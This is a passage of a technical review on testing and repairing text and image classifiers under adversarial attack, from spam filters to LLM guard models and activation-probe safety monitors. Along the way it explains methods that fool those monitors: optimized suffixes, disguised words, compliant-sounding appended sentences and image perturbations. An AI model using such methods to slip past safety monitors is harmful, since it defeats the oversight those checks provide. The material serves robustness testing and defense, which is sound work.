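Step 2 uses projected gradient descent on TF-IDF values instead of embeddings. The projection keeps the values within an allowed region, such as a set distance from the originals. The search doesn't produce any text until step 5. If the SVM is linear, a tester could find the same words by sorting the SVM's weights.

Step 4 limits the list to words a spammer can add without changing the offer. It's a crude rule, because one spam message containing a word excludes it, even if 500 legitimate messages contain it too. It also lets in rare words by chance. In a collection that is half spam, about 310 of every 10,000 neutral words found in five messages each would appear only in legitimate mail. Rare words also have high TF-IDF values, so each added copy changes the filter's input more.

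Step 5 is necessary because the altered values may not correspond to any possible message. Suppose the search raises the value of the rare word in the example from 0 to 0.010. One copy of the word gives 0.038, and a sender can add only whole copies. Adding words also makes the message longer, which lowers the frequency of every word already in it. Adding eleven words to a 200-word message lowers those frequencies by about 5 percent, whatever the words are, so the test needs a control that adds eleven random words.

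*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reports that the 2021 work used email from the Enron collection and attacked SVMs, logistic regression, decision trees and a nearest-neighbor classifier. A 2022 follow-up by Cheng and colleagues added more datasets and two other ways of representing text. Tang and Li report that the magic words worked against the SVM they came from, SVMs with different features, and other types of model. Li was a coauthor of both earlier papers, so this isn't an independent assessment. The transfer is plausible, though, because models trained on similar mail can learn the same associations.

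### Magic words against language models

Tang and Li then tried the words on two language models, GPT-2 and BERT, which they had trained further as spam classifiers. They found 11 magic words in the Enron collection and 23 in LingSpam, a collection of 2,827 emails mainly from a mailing list for linguists. They also wrote sentences containing the words, because they expected models that use word order to respond more strongly to coherent text. The table gives the percentage of Enron spam that each model missed after two passes through the training data.

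| Position of added text | GPT-2, words | GPT-2, sentence | BERT, words | BERT, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing added | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| after first sentence | 32.8 | 49.8 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| after second sentence | 25.0 | 23.4 | 16.9 | 23.2 |
| after third sentence | 10.2 | 11.3 | 13.1 | 5.0 |
| end | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The 100 percent figures are weaker evidence of failure than they appear, because both models process only the first 32 tokens of each message. The Enron sentence has 27 words and seven punctuation marks, so it exceeds 32 tokens even before the tokenizer splits any unusual names. With that sentence at the start, the model would have received none of the original spam, and "legitimate" was a reasonable label for the text it did receive.

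The length limit could also explain why the effect weakens when text is added later in the message. Text added at the end of a long email falls outside the 32 tokens and can't affect the verdict. Tang and Li instead attribute the decline to the way language models use early context. Repeating the test with a longer limit, and with random words as a control, would help show which explanation is right. The results for text added after the first sentence are more interesting because some of the spam still falls within the limit, although the added text pushes out part of the offer.

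The magic words from Enron are mostly names of people, products and services, several of them tied to the company, while those from LingSpam are largely the vocabulary of academic linguistics. Hotoğlu and colleagues explain that the legitimate mail in the Enron collection came from employees' mailboxes and the spam came from four other sources. A classifier can therefore do well by recognizing Enron's internal business. Selective collection produces this kind of dataset artifact, and the Enron words would probably be far less useful against a filter trained at another company.

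Tang and Li also tested each model on collections it hadn't trained on. BERT trained on Enron was 98.9 percent accurate on Enron mail but 86.2 percent accurate on LingSpam. On a collection of text messages, its accuracy was 30.8 percent, and it classified 79.9 percent of the legitimate messages as spam. GPT-2 trained on LingSpam missed 32.2 percent of the spam in Enron. Tang and Li call these tests "poisoning" attacks, but they are ordinary accuracy tests on messages from another source, and nobody tampered with the training data. A developer can run them without gradients before starting a search.

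### Model size and attack compute

Howe and colleagues also used the Enron collection for their spam task, but with much larger models and a stronger attack. They built their classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion).

On unaltered mail, the smallest Pythia model was at least 98.0 percent accurate and the largest at least 99.0 percent. The smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models both reached at least 99.5 percent. The largest Pythia model is about 1,500 times the size of the smallest, but this ordinary test showed almost no difference between them.

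The main attack was the greedy coordinate gradient search described earlier, which optimizes ten added tokens for each message. Howe and colleagues put them at the end of the email, just before the word that prompts the model to classify it. They left out messages longer than 1,000 tokens so the models could read both the email and the added tokens. This avoids the main problem with the magic-word test, where text at the end often went unread.

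Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. When Howe and colleagues tested Pythia on film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100 percent of the time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, increasing the size from 123.7 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the attack's success rate. Larger Qwen2.5 models were also no more robust on spam than smaller ones. Results from the random-token baseline were similarly mixed across the Pythia models.

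The spam tests also used BEAST, a black-box attack that builds a 25-token addition one token at a time. At each step, it keeps the seven best partial additions and tries seven next tokens for each, drawn from a small language model. Extra compute increased BEAST's success faster against larger models than against smaller ones. With the gradient search on Pythia, extra compute generally increased success faster against smaller models. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks could draw the wrong conclusion about whether a larger model would help.

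BEAST's additions were also hard to detect as unusual text. Howe and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average loss per token, in every ten-token stretch of 21 emails and chatbot conversations. The attack raised the highest perplexity in only two of them. The originals already contained stretches at least as unusual, so a filter that blocked unusual text would also have blocked some unaltered messages.

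More compute steadily increased the success rate. Howe and colleagues model the relationship as

ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10ᵇκᵃ

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the compute spent on the attack, and a and b are fitted constants. The left side is the odds of success, and a determines how fast they rise. As an invented example, suppose an attack succeeds 50 percent of the time, so the odds are 1. If a is 1, ten times the compute gives odds of 10, or a success rate of 91 percent. If a is 0.5, it gives odds of 3.2, or 76 percent. Since the curve has no natural stopping point short of 100 percent, a tester who reports success at several budgets gives a much better idea of the filter's robustness than one who reports a single figure.

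Before any adversarial training, an attack on the Pythia spam filters succeeded 50 percent of the time using one millionth of the compute spent on pretraining, the model's initial training on general text. By the paper's estimates, running one token through a model with N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations, and pretraining on one token takes about 6N. Pythia was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10¹² × N operations. A millionth of that is enough to run about 900,000 tokens through the model.

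If the email and its instructions total 300 tokens, that budget allows 3,000 runs of the classifier. Each round of the gradient search tests 128 candidates and computes one gradient, which takes about as much compute as three more runs, so the budget covers about 23 rounds per message. N cancels out, so the number of rounds is the same for small and large models, although each round takes more compute on a large one. To reach a given success rate, the attack consistently needed more rounds on the larger Pythia models than on the smaller ones, but a similar number on Qwen2.5 models of all sizes.

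Howe and colleagues' 50 percent figure includes every correct verdict that the attack changes, whether the message is spam or legitimate mail. If the test messages were evenly divided between the two, an overall rate of 50 percent could mean 50 percent for each, or 80 percent for spam and 20 percent for legitimate mail, and an operator would respond differently to those two results.

### Faults that black-box tests found

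Hotoğlu and colleagues attacked six types of neural spam filter without using gradients. They trained the filters on Enron, SpamAssassin and TREC 2007, three public collections that together contain almost 70,000 spam messages and more than 48,000 legitimate ones. Four use standard designs: a dense network, a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (an LSTM), and an LSTM with an attention layer. The other two are a transformer trained from scratch and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT pretrained on general text.

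Their most effective way of choosing words to edit, and one of the simplest, was to give the LSTM filter each word by itself and record the spam probability, which takes one query per word. They then edited the highest-scoring words in spam and the lowest-scoring words in legitimate mail, and ran the edited messages through all six filters. The table gives percentage accuracy on Enron mail and on emails written by an AI model.

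| Filter | No attack | Words deleted | Letters inserted | Words replaced by an "unknown" marker | AI-written emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 45.6 |
| Dense network | 98.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 32.2 |
| CNN | 98.9 | 77.6 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 39.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 39.8 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 39.6 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 81.3 | 63.7 | 55.4 | 71.0 |

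The choice of words greatly affected the results. Hotoğlu and colleagues also tried scoring each word by how much the LSTM's output changed when they replaced it within a message. This took hours, while the faster method took less than a minute. Deleting the words it selected reduced the LSTM's accuracy only to 96.7 percent, compared with 65.4 percent for the faster method. Some of those errors may not be real, though, because deleting the words that most suggest spam can also delete the offer, leaving text that may no longer be spam.

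For every filter except DistilBERT, inserting letters into words did as much damage as deleting the words, to within one percentage point. The reason may be that these five filters use a vocabulary of whole words, so a misspelled word is effectively missing. This is likelier than Hotoğlu and colleagues' suggestion that changing a word's length makes it resemble other words, and it would also explain why altering more than 30 percent of a word's letters made little further difference.

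Swapping or replacing letters lowered accuracy less, leaving the LSTM at about 85 percent. If a misspelled word has the same effect as a missing one, those edits must have left some words unchanged, perhaps the short ones. DistilBERT splits unfamiliar words into fragments, and these fragments may themselves be the problem, because it lost much more accuracy from inserted letters than from deleted words.

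Replacing words with synonyms had little effect, and the LSTM's accuracy stayed at 96.3 percent. This is weak evidence of robustness, because many of the selected words had no synonym and went unchanged. The paper also reports tests with added sentences, but several rows of those results are exact duplicates, so the figures are unreliable.

For the AI-written emails, GPT-3.5 produced 500 spam messages and 500 ordinary ones. Five of the six filters did worse than random guessing, which would have been right half the time. The LSTM put 900 of the 1,000 emails in the same category. Nobody had searched for words to mislead it, so unfamiliar writing was apparently enough to cause the errors. These results resemble Tang and Li's cross-collection results and suggest that the filters had learned what mail in the Enron collection looks like more than what separates spam from ordinary mail. DistilBERT's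 earlier training on general text may have helped it reach 71.0 percent.

Black-box tests found problems with spelling and writing style that a search for ten added tokens would have missed. They would be much less likely to find a word that matters only in a particular context, because the scoring method tests each word alone. It makes sense to start with misspellings and mail from other sources, which take little effort to test, and then use the gradient to look for tokens to add.

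### From a text classifier to a mail system

A working mail service looks at more than the text. Vakanski describes checks of the message's headers and the sender's address, and lookups in lists of known spammers, some of which run before the content filter. Services also check SPF, DKIM and DMARC records to help tell whether mail comes from the domain it claims. The published tests leave most of this out. Tang and Li used only the subject and body, and Hotoğlu and colleagues removed links, numbers and punctuation before training. These tests can't show whether a filter relies too heavily on a link or a sending domain.

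A token can change the full system's score by as much as it changes the text score, even when the attack's success rate differs. Suppose a mail service adds a text score to a sender score and blocks any message whose total is above 0. The fake invoice from the earlier example has a text score of 1.5, and the trigger token lowers it by 2.4, to −0.9. If the sender has a bad record that adds 2.0, the total falls from 3.5 to 1.1 and the service still blocks the message. If the invoice comes from a hijacked account whose good record subtracts 1.0, the same 2.4 drop lowers the total from 0.5 to −1.9 and the message gets through.

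The extra checks also affect which senders have legitimate mail marked as spam. If the text filter gives too much weight to a harmless word, a good sender record can still keep a regular supplier's invoice out of the spam folder. Someone writing for the first time from a new domain has no such record, so the same fault could send that person's mail to spam.

The success rate of a white-box attack may also greatly overstate what an outside spammer could do, but such a spammer could still exploit some faults. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) notes that researchers have simulated such attackers by adding the most frequent words from legitimate mail to spam. Vakanski describes another approach, in which an attacker queries a filter to train an imitation of it, finds messages that defeat the imitation, and sends them to the real filter. A tester can estimate this risk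 by running the gradient search on a separately trained filter and checking how many of the resulting messages also get past the real one.

User reports and retraining can make a test result out of date. In Vakanski's lecture, a filter blocks messages that score above 1.0. Two words typical of a loan advertisement score 1.0 and 1.5, for a total of 2.5. The spammer adds two place names worth −1.0 each, which lowers the total to 0.5. Retraining then changes the weights to 1.5 and 2.0 for the spam words and −0.5 for each place name, and the total returns to 2.5. The place names no longer get the message past the filter, but a new search might find other words that do, so developers often need to repeat the search after retraining.

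Spammers have also avoided text classifiers altogether by putting their advertisements into pictures. Image classifiers have similar weaknesses. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers* (2021) cites a neural network that was 99 percent accurate on real image spam but only 83 and 68 percent on two sets of deliberately modified images. In the paper's own tests, the strongest attack was a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to many images, much as a universal trigger adds the same words to many messages.

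A developer can test how much a text classifier's failure matters in practice by sending the edited messages through the whole mail system from both new and established test accounts. Each account should also send the unedited messages. If the system blocks the originals but delivers the edited versions from the same account, changing the words can get a message past the whole system as well as the classifier.

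## What the tests show in toxicity classifiers and guard models

An early attack on toxicity classifiers took its words from a linear model, as did the magic-word attack on spam filters a year later. Researchers have since examined the internals of neural classifiers to see how an attack works, and have tested guard models that check text against a written rule or screen images.

### Disguised words and padding

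Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, assumed that people who post abuse can't see a classifier's weights or scores but can download labeled comments. They trained a logistic regression on about 1.8 million public comments, each represented as a bag of words. Sorting the regression's weights was enough to find the influential words, and they kept the 50,000 most strongly associated with toxicity.

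They then altered test comments in two ways. They disguised listed words by shuffling the inner letters, substituting similar-looking characters or using a near misspelling. They diluted what remained by copying stretches of unlisted words from the comment and pasting them at the end. The table gives recall, the percentage of toxic comments each classifier caught. FastText and ELMo are older ways of computing embeddings, and each fed a recurrent network.

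| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | After the attack | Tweets | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.2 | 34.4 | 62.1 | 24.6 |
| fastText | 90.2 | 48.5 | 63.3 | 35.0 |
| ELMo | 88.7 | 56.9 | 59.6 | 35.0 |
| BERT | 91.4 | 59.7 | 72.1 | 34.2 |

Every classifier lost more than a third of its recall, although the word list came from a separate linear model trained on separate comments. The neural classifiers had evidently learned many of the same associations as that model.

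Disguising words caused most of the drop in recall, because it removes evidence of abuse that padding leaves in place. On the Wikipedia comments, BERT's recall fell to 60.8 percent with disguise alone, but was 88.2 percent with padding alone. On the tweets, disguise alone reduced recall to 31.3 percent, slightly lower than with both edits together.

Some of the lost recall may be due to alterations that damaged the text. A list of 50,000 words includes many that aren't insults, and the paper's examples include scrambled versions of "nothing" and "needs". Kurita and colleagues had ten people rate original and altered versions of 200 comments, and found no statistically significant drop in perceived toxicity. The original seemed more toxic in 14 percent of cases. But only half of the comments were toxic to begin with, so the share among toxic comments could be as high as 28 percent.

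### Following an attack through the layers

Testers can use activation patching to find out what the added or altered text does inside BERT, which a table of recall figures doesn't show. As *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes it, the tester runs the model on one text, replaces some of its internal values with values saved from a run on another text, and measures how the output changes.

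In a constructed example, a classifier blocks text with a logit above 0. A harmful request followed by ten neutral tokens has a logit of 3.0. The same request followed by ten tokens from a gradient search has a logit of −1.0, so the classifier allows it. Both texts have the same length, so their positions line up. The tester repeats the second run but gives one neuron, a single number computed inside a layer, the values it had at the ten added positions in the first run. The logit rises to 1.4. The share of the attack's effect that this patch undoes is

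(s_patched − s_attacked) / (s_neutral − s_attacked) = (1.4 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 60 percent.

The tester should also patch in the other direction, copying the neuron's values from the attacked run into the neutral run. If this lowers the logit only from 3.0 to 2.0, which is 25 percent of the attack's effect, then the attack depends heavily on this neuron but also needs others.

The standard BERT model has 36,864 such neurons at each position, so patching them one at a time would be very slow. Attribution patching estimates every neuron's effect from one gradient, as HotFlip does for every token. The estimate is the change in the neuron's value multiplied by the derivative of the logit with respect to it. If the value falls from 2.5 to 0.5 and the derivative is −1.0, the predicted change in the logit is +2.0, compared with an actual change of 2.4. The estimate has the same weakness as HotFlip's,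 so the tester should confirm the highest-ranked neurons with real patches.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) used both methods on four safety classifiers from the BERT family. The attacks were suffixes (tokens added to the end of a text) found by greedy coordinate gradient search. Their effect first appeared at the suffix positions in the early layers' multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Attention, which moves information between positions, then carried the effect to the rest of the text through the keys at the suffix positions. A key is a list of numbers that helps determine how much other positions draw on a given one.

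Earlier explanations of such attacks focused on the attention stage, where the suffix draws attention away from the request. The new study found that independently optimized attacks converged on a small set of interpretable MLP neurons. Wallace and colleagues had found that many different triggers can work about equally well against one classifier. If those triggers act through the same few neurons, a developer who counts each trigger as a separate fault will greatly overestimate the number of faults.

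An interpretation of a neuron can be wrong, so it needs its own test. If a neuron responds to a certain kind of text, ordinary text of that kind should also mislead the classifier. Readable examples written on this basis misled the classifier and also NVIDIA's NemoGuard safety monitors, which are about ten times larger. This is good evidence that the classifiers had learned a general but mistaken pattern and weren't just reacting to gibberish. It doesn't establish that NemoGuard contains matching neurons, because two models can make the same mistake through different internal mechanisms.

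*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine guard models from six families that check a chatbot's answers, and found that wording typical of a refusal makes them more likely to classify an answer as safe. The effect was stronger when the wording expressed a more complete refusal, and it persisted when the wording was moved elsewhere in the answer. It overlapped only partly with the guard models' own predictions of whether an answer was a refusal, so mistaking answers for refusals can't fully explain it. The models probably learned this shortcut from their training data, which developers often build with safety-trained chatbots, whose refusals are nearly always safe.

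The paper also traced this shortcut to a small set of neurons and attention heads. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (2025) found that the guard models it studied similarly relied on particular keywords and did much worse when the mix of keywords changed.

### Guard models that ignore the rule

Some guard models receive a written rule along with the text and decide whether the text breaks it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rule affects the decision. The study also audited an activation probe, which scores a text from the internal values of the language model that processes it.

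The probe uses a(x), the list of internal values at the last token of text x. The tester averages these lists over a few texts that follow the rules and over a few that break them, subtracts the second average from the first, and scales the difference to length one. This gives a direction d. The score of a new text x is a(x)·d, and a higher score means the text looks more compliant. Ten labeled pairs of texts are enough to set up the probe.

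They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random violation as riskier than a random compliant case. Guessing gives 0.5. On cases from 20 regulatory domains, with the statement of each outcome removed, the probe scored 0.952. It scored 0.955 both when they deleted the rule and when they replaced it with one from another domain. When they kept the rule but deleted the description of the case, the score fell to 0.563.

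The probe had apparently learned surface features of violations, such as wording and tone. A bag-of-words classifier scored 0.896 on the same cases, and a direction fitted only on film reviews, to separate favorable from unfavorable ones, scored 0.914. Sadhu and colleagues had decided before the experiment that the probe should beat the best such baseline in at least 12 of the 20 domains, but it did so in 11. A random direction scored 0.714 when they used the model layer where it performed best, so the probe's 0.952 is less impressive than it looks. The probe did pick up something beyond surface features, because it still scored 0.771 after they removed the influence of vocabulary, sentiment and length, compared with 0.587 for random directions.

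These cases can't show whether a detector uses the rule, because the description alone is nearly enough to predict the answer. Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote 200 sets of four cases, each combining two rules with two descriptions. In one set, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps the limits. The two descriptions are of a retail account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500.

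| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | violation | compliant |
| Second rule | compliant | violation |

Each set of four cases combines two rules with two descriptions. Each rule and each description appears once with each label, so neither predicts the answer alone. Random guessing would get all four cases right 6.25 percent of the time. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two widely used guard models, did so at most 0.5 percent of the time. A detector that ignores the rule should score below chance, because it gives each description the same verdict under both rules and can never get all four cases right. These two models sort text into fixed categories and never receive the rule, so their results show only that they are unsuitable for this task.

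Latent Policy Guard is a more serious case because its developers designed it to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. It got all four right in 1 percent of the sets. In a second test, it flagged 182 of 200 violations when it had the correct rule in a list with four irrelevant ones. Deleting the correct rule changed the verdict to "safe" in only 44.5 percent of these cases, and replacing it with a version that permits the conduct changed the verdict in 7.1 percent. Yet the model cited the correct rule's position in the list 91 to 95 percent of the time, so a tester who took that citation as evidence of the model's reasoning would have been badly misled.

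A general-purpose language model of similar size did far better when it could reason step by step before answering. It got all four cases right in about three quarters of a sample of 40 sets, but in none of the sets when it had to answer in a single token. The reasoning version had much more computing time, but its results show that the task is solvable.

### A fixed attack and an adaptive one

Since the probe takes its score from the last token, text near the end can have an outsized effect. Sadhu and colleagues appended one sentence in the tone of a compliant report, without removing the violation. The added sentence reversed the verdict on 72.4 percent of the violations the probe had caught, but on only 3.4 percent of those caught by a bag-of-words classifier. A sentence placed before the case had almost no effect on the probe. Moving a suspect phrase to another position, as described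 earlier for single tokens, exposes this fault without gradients.

The same probe seemed much sturdier when used to choose among a language model's responses. Sadhu and colleagues had a model write five responses to each of 541 prompts with requirements that software can check, and used the probe to select the most compliant one. The selected responses passed the check 5.2 percentage points more often than responses chosen at random. When they added a fixed compliant-sounding sentence to the end of responses that failed the check, the pass rate of the selected responses fell by only 1.1 points, which could have been chance. The responses were about 1,000 tokens long, so a 13-token sentence had little effect on the score after so much varied text. In about a fifth of them, the model's length limit cut the sentence off entirely.

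A tester who stopped there would have reported that the monitor was robust. Sadhu and colleagues then ran greedy coordinate gradient search directly against the probe's score, with 12 added tokens and 40 rounds. The optimized tokens raised a response's score by 1.66, compared with 0.10 for the fixed sentence. On the 20 attacked prompts, the pass rate of the selected responses fell from 70 percent to zero. Of the 53 altered responses, 52 still failed the software check, so the attack had changed their scores without making them compliant.

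The drop to zero doesn't estimate the rate over all 541 prompts, because the 20 tested were ones on which an attack was possible. It does show that the first result depended on the attack rather than on the monitor's strength. The fixed sentence was a reasonable stand-in for an attacker who knows roughly how compliant text sounds, but a poor one for an attacker who has the weights and optimizes against the score itself.

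### Harmless inputs that guard models block

Kurita and colleagues focused on missed abuse, reasoning that people who post harmless comments have no reason to want them blocked. Guard models block many harmless requests even without an attack. Sadhu and colleagues measured false positives on three kinds of harmless prompt: ordinary instructions, prompts from XSTest that contain alarming words, and prompts from OR-Bench that are meant to look harmful. The table gives the percentage blocked.

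| Guard model | Ordinary instructions | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.3 | 1.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.1 | 5.6 | 56.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.2 | 3.2 | 19.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A tester who tried only ordinary instructions would have judged all four almost free of false positives. The smallest model has zeros in the last row because it blocked few prompts of any kind, so they aren't a sign of quality. Its average F1 score, which counts misses as well as false positives, was 34.9 out of 100 on seven safety benchmarks, compared with 79.3 for WildGuard.

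An attacker can also cause false positives by altering content that other people will use. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who slightly alters ordinary photographs and posts them online. When people download one and submit it to an image-editing service, the service's guard model rejects their request. The attacker might be a competitor who wants the service to seem unreliable.

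The search resembles the one toward "blocked" in text, but it can follow the gradient directly because pixels can change by small amounts. The attacker doesn't know what request will accompany the image, so Shi and colleagues added a second loss term to make the image itself look unsafe to the guard model, whatever the request. This term moves the image's internal representation toward those of a varied set of unsafe images.

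The experiment tested four guard models on 200 everyday images, 100 from each of two public datasets. One of the models had first classified the images as safe. The table gives the attack success rates when each color value could change by up to 16/255, or about 6 percent of its range. The requests were realistic and had not been used in the search.

| Guard model | First dataset | Second dataset |
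|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 82.8% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard | 85.9% | 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 75.6% | 77.2% |

Each dataset has 100 images, so rates near 80 percent have a margin of error of up to about eight points, and the differences between the models may be due to chance. On unaltered images, the rates were at most 0.4 percent.

The results also show why a tester has to measure an attack's success on inputs that weren't used to optimize it. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, an older method that used only the guard model's output succeeded 96.5 percent of the time with the requests it had trained on, but 68.7 percent of the time with new ones. The new method succeeded 98.9 percent of the time with training requests and 82.8 percent with new ones, so its advantage was much larger on new requests.

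Ordinary image processing gave only partial protection. With a smaller limit of 8/255, the attack's success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision was 78.4 percent. JPEG compression reduced it to 71.2 percent, and smoothing to 61.4 percent. Shi and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, based on their own inspection and a standard measure of visual difference. Identical images score zero on that measure, and the altered images scored 0.21 at the smaller limit and 0.31 at the larger one. Ratings from people who didn't know which images were altered would be stronger evidence.

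Images optimized against one guard model fooled the others less than 4 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models' different image encoders, the components that turn pictures into numbers. The text attacks in this section transferred much better, both from a linear model's word list to BERT and from small BERT classifiers to NemoGuard. Those attacks used language patterns that separately trained models are likely to share, while the altered pixels exploited details of one encoder. The image attack's success rates therefore overstate the risk to a developer whose weights are private, but a service that runs an openly available guard model is fully exposed.

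### Misspelling and rewording

Someone without access to a model's weights can still misspell a word or rephrase a request. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 guard models on harmful text with typing errors, disguised keywords, ciphers and veiled expressions. Most of the models missed harmful text after simple changes like these. Bassani and Sanchez also tried attacks designed to get past chatbots' safety training, including role-play and added tokens. A single added token caused the guard models to misclassify text 44.5 percent of the time on average. Individual models may differ widely from that average, so a developer needs the figure for its own model.

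Guard models can fail as badly on new wording as on disguised wording. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on the public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones. For one of IBM's Granite Guardian models, the gap was only 6.5 percentage points.

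Some models may have seen the public prompts in training, as Young suggests, but the new prompts were also harder, since many presented a harmful request as business or academic work. The new set also had a smaller share of harmless prompts. By the paper's totals, 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, compared with 500 of the 1,300 public ones, so a filter that allowed everything would score 7 percent on the new set and 38 percent on the public set. Rewriting the public prompts while keeping each request the same would be a cleaner test of whether a model had memorized their wording.

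Tests like these find failures that a search for added tokens can't, because such a search doesn't change the original words. A search that replaces tokens may also miss them. A misspelled word often splits into several fragments, so no single replacement produces it. A veiled expression may differ from the original in every word, and the first few replacements may not lower the classifier's score. In that case, a gradient search that keeps only improvements would stop before reaching the veiled expression. People can write it in one step because they know what the request means.

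But people try only what occurs to them. Suppose that 25 of the 50,000 tokens in a guard model's vocabulary would each get a particular harmful request past it, and that none of the 25 is obviously related to the subject. Someone who picked 50 tokens without knowing which ones work would include one of the 25 about 2.5 percent of the time, while a gradient search ranks all 50,000. Sadhu and colleagues' fixed sentence and optimized suffix are a real example of this difference.

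Rewording can also make a tester count false failures, because a reworded request may no longer be harmful in practice. For instance, it may be in a cipher that the chatbot behind the guard model can't read either. The tester should send reworded requests to the chatbot too, and count a failure only if the guard model allows the request and the chatbot understands it.

A guard model may also withstand each kind of change alone but fail when they are combined. If a harmful request has a logit of 3.0, neither a misspelling that lowers it by 1.8 nor an added token that lowers it by 1.6 changes the verdict alone. If the effects add up, the two together lower the logit to −0.4 and the request gets through. A tester can look for these cases by starting a gradient search from each reworded request that the guard model still blocks.

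## Repairing the model and testing it again

The right repair depends on why the verdict changes. If the training data ties a token to one label, the developer can add contrasting examples, which are messages that contain the token but have the other label. If many unrelated additions change the verdict, no list of words will cover them all, so the developer can instead use adversarial training, which retrains the model on successful attacks with their correct labels. If the failure depends on a few network components, the developer can try switching them off. Any of these repairs can leave the fault in place or create a new one, so the developer has to attack the repaired model too.

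### Contrasting examples

In the constructed example of the fake invoice, adding "parish" gets the message past the filter. Suppose 40 training messages contain the word, 38 of them legitimate and 2 spam. If the two classes contain equal numbers of words, the word's weight in a naive Bayes filter is log(2/38), or −2.94. Adding 36 spam messages that contain "parish" to the training set brings the count to 38 of each and the weight to zero.

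But the new messages contain other words as well. If they all concern the hire of a hall, "hall" becomes a sign of spam. To prevent this, the developer can write a legitimate message to go with each spam message, using as much of the same wording as possible:

- Spam: "The invoice for the parish hall is overdue. Pay through this link today or lose your deposit."
- Legitimate: "The invoice for the village hall is overdue. The treasurer will pay it after Tuesday's meeting."

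The two messages should differ in the demand for immediate payment through a link, because that is a reasonable basis for the verdict. They also differ in "parish" and "village". If every legitimate message used "village", that word would become a sign of legitimate mail, just as "parish" was. Using a different noun in each of the 36 legitimate messages avoids this. The table gives the weights without adjusting for small changes in the total word count.

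| Word | Original count (spam, legitimate) | Original weight | 36 spam messages added | 36 pairs, always "village" | 36 pairs, different nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "parish" | 2, 38 | −2.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "hall" | 20, 20 | 0 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| "village" | 15, 15 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 | −0.06 |

A neural classifier has no table of weights to check, so the developer has to repeat the earlier test, inserting the suspect word and a neutral one into the same messages. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same comparison for harmless prompts. The developer can run the test before and after the repair, using sentences left out of the retraining.

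There is little direct evidence on how well contrasting examples work. Li and colleagues suggest training on harmless examples that resemble attacks, but they didn't test the idea and say its effect on attack detection is unclear. OpenAI has patched a moderation model with synthetic examples of this kind. In the reasoning-model experiment described earlier, harmless requests built around random words produced about two thirds of the improvement that carefully chosen words did. A developer should therefore compare the contrasting examples with an equal number of ordinary ones.

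### Adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't require a suspect word, because a search supplies the examples. Howe and colleagues used the following loop on their spam filters and other classifiers:

1. Run the attack against the current model on a random subset of the training messages.
2. Add the attacked messages to a pool with their correct labels. Each round added 200.
3. Build a training set of 1,000 messages by sampling from the pool and from the unaltered messages.
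4. Train the model on this set, save a copy, and return to step 1.

The loop repeats the search because a model that has learned to block one set of strings may still allow others. The unaltered messages help the model stay accurate on ordinary mail, and its accuracy on unaltered validation messages usually stayed the same or improved.

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent after five rounds of training and only 1,000 attacked messages. Further rounds brought the rate below 5 percent for models of every size. Adversarial training that used 0.001 percent of pretraining compute cut the success rate of attacks on the Pythia spam filters from 50 percent to less than 10 percent at the same attack budget.

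Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked messages, to reach a given level of robustness. But they used more compute per round and in total. Some of their lead may have existed before the training, since larger models that started with an advantage kept it but didn't increase it.

Finding the attacks probably takes most of the compute. Suppose each search runs for ten rounds and tests 128 candidates per round. Attacking 200 messages then takes 256,000 runs of the classifier. Training on 1,000 messages of the same length takes about as much compute as 3,000 runs, because a training step takes roughly three times as much as a run. Howe and colleagues note that methods that alter a model's internal values can find attacked examples with less compute than a search over tokens.

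### Which side gains from more compute

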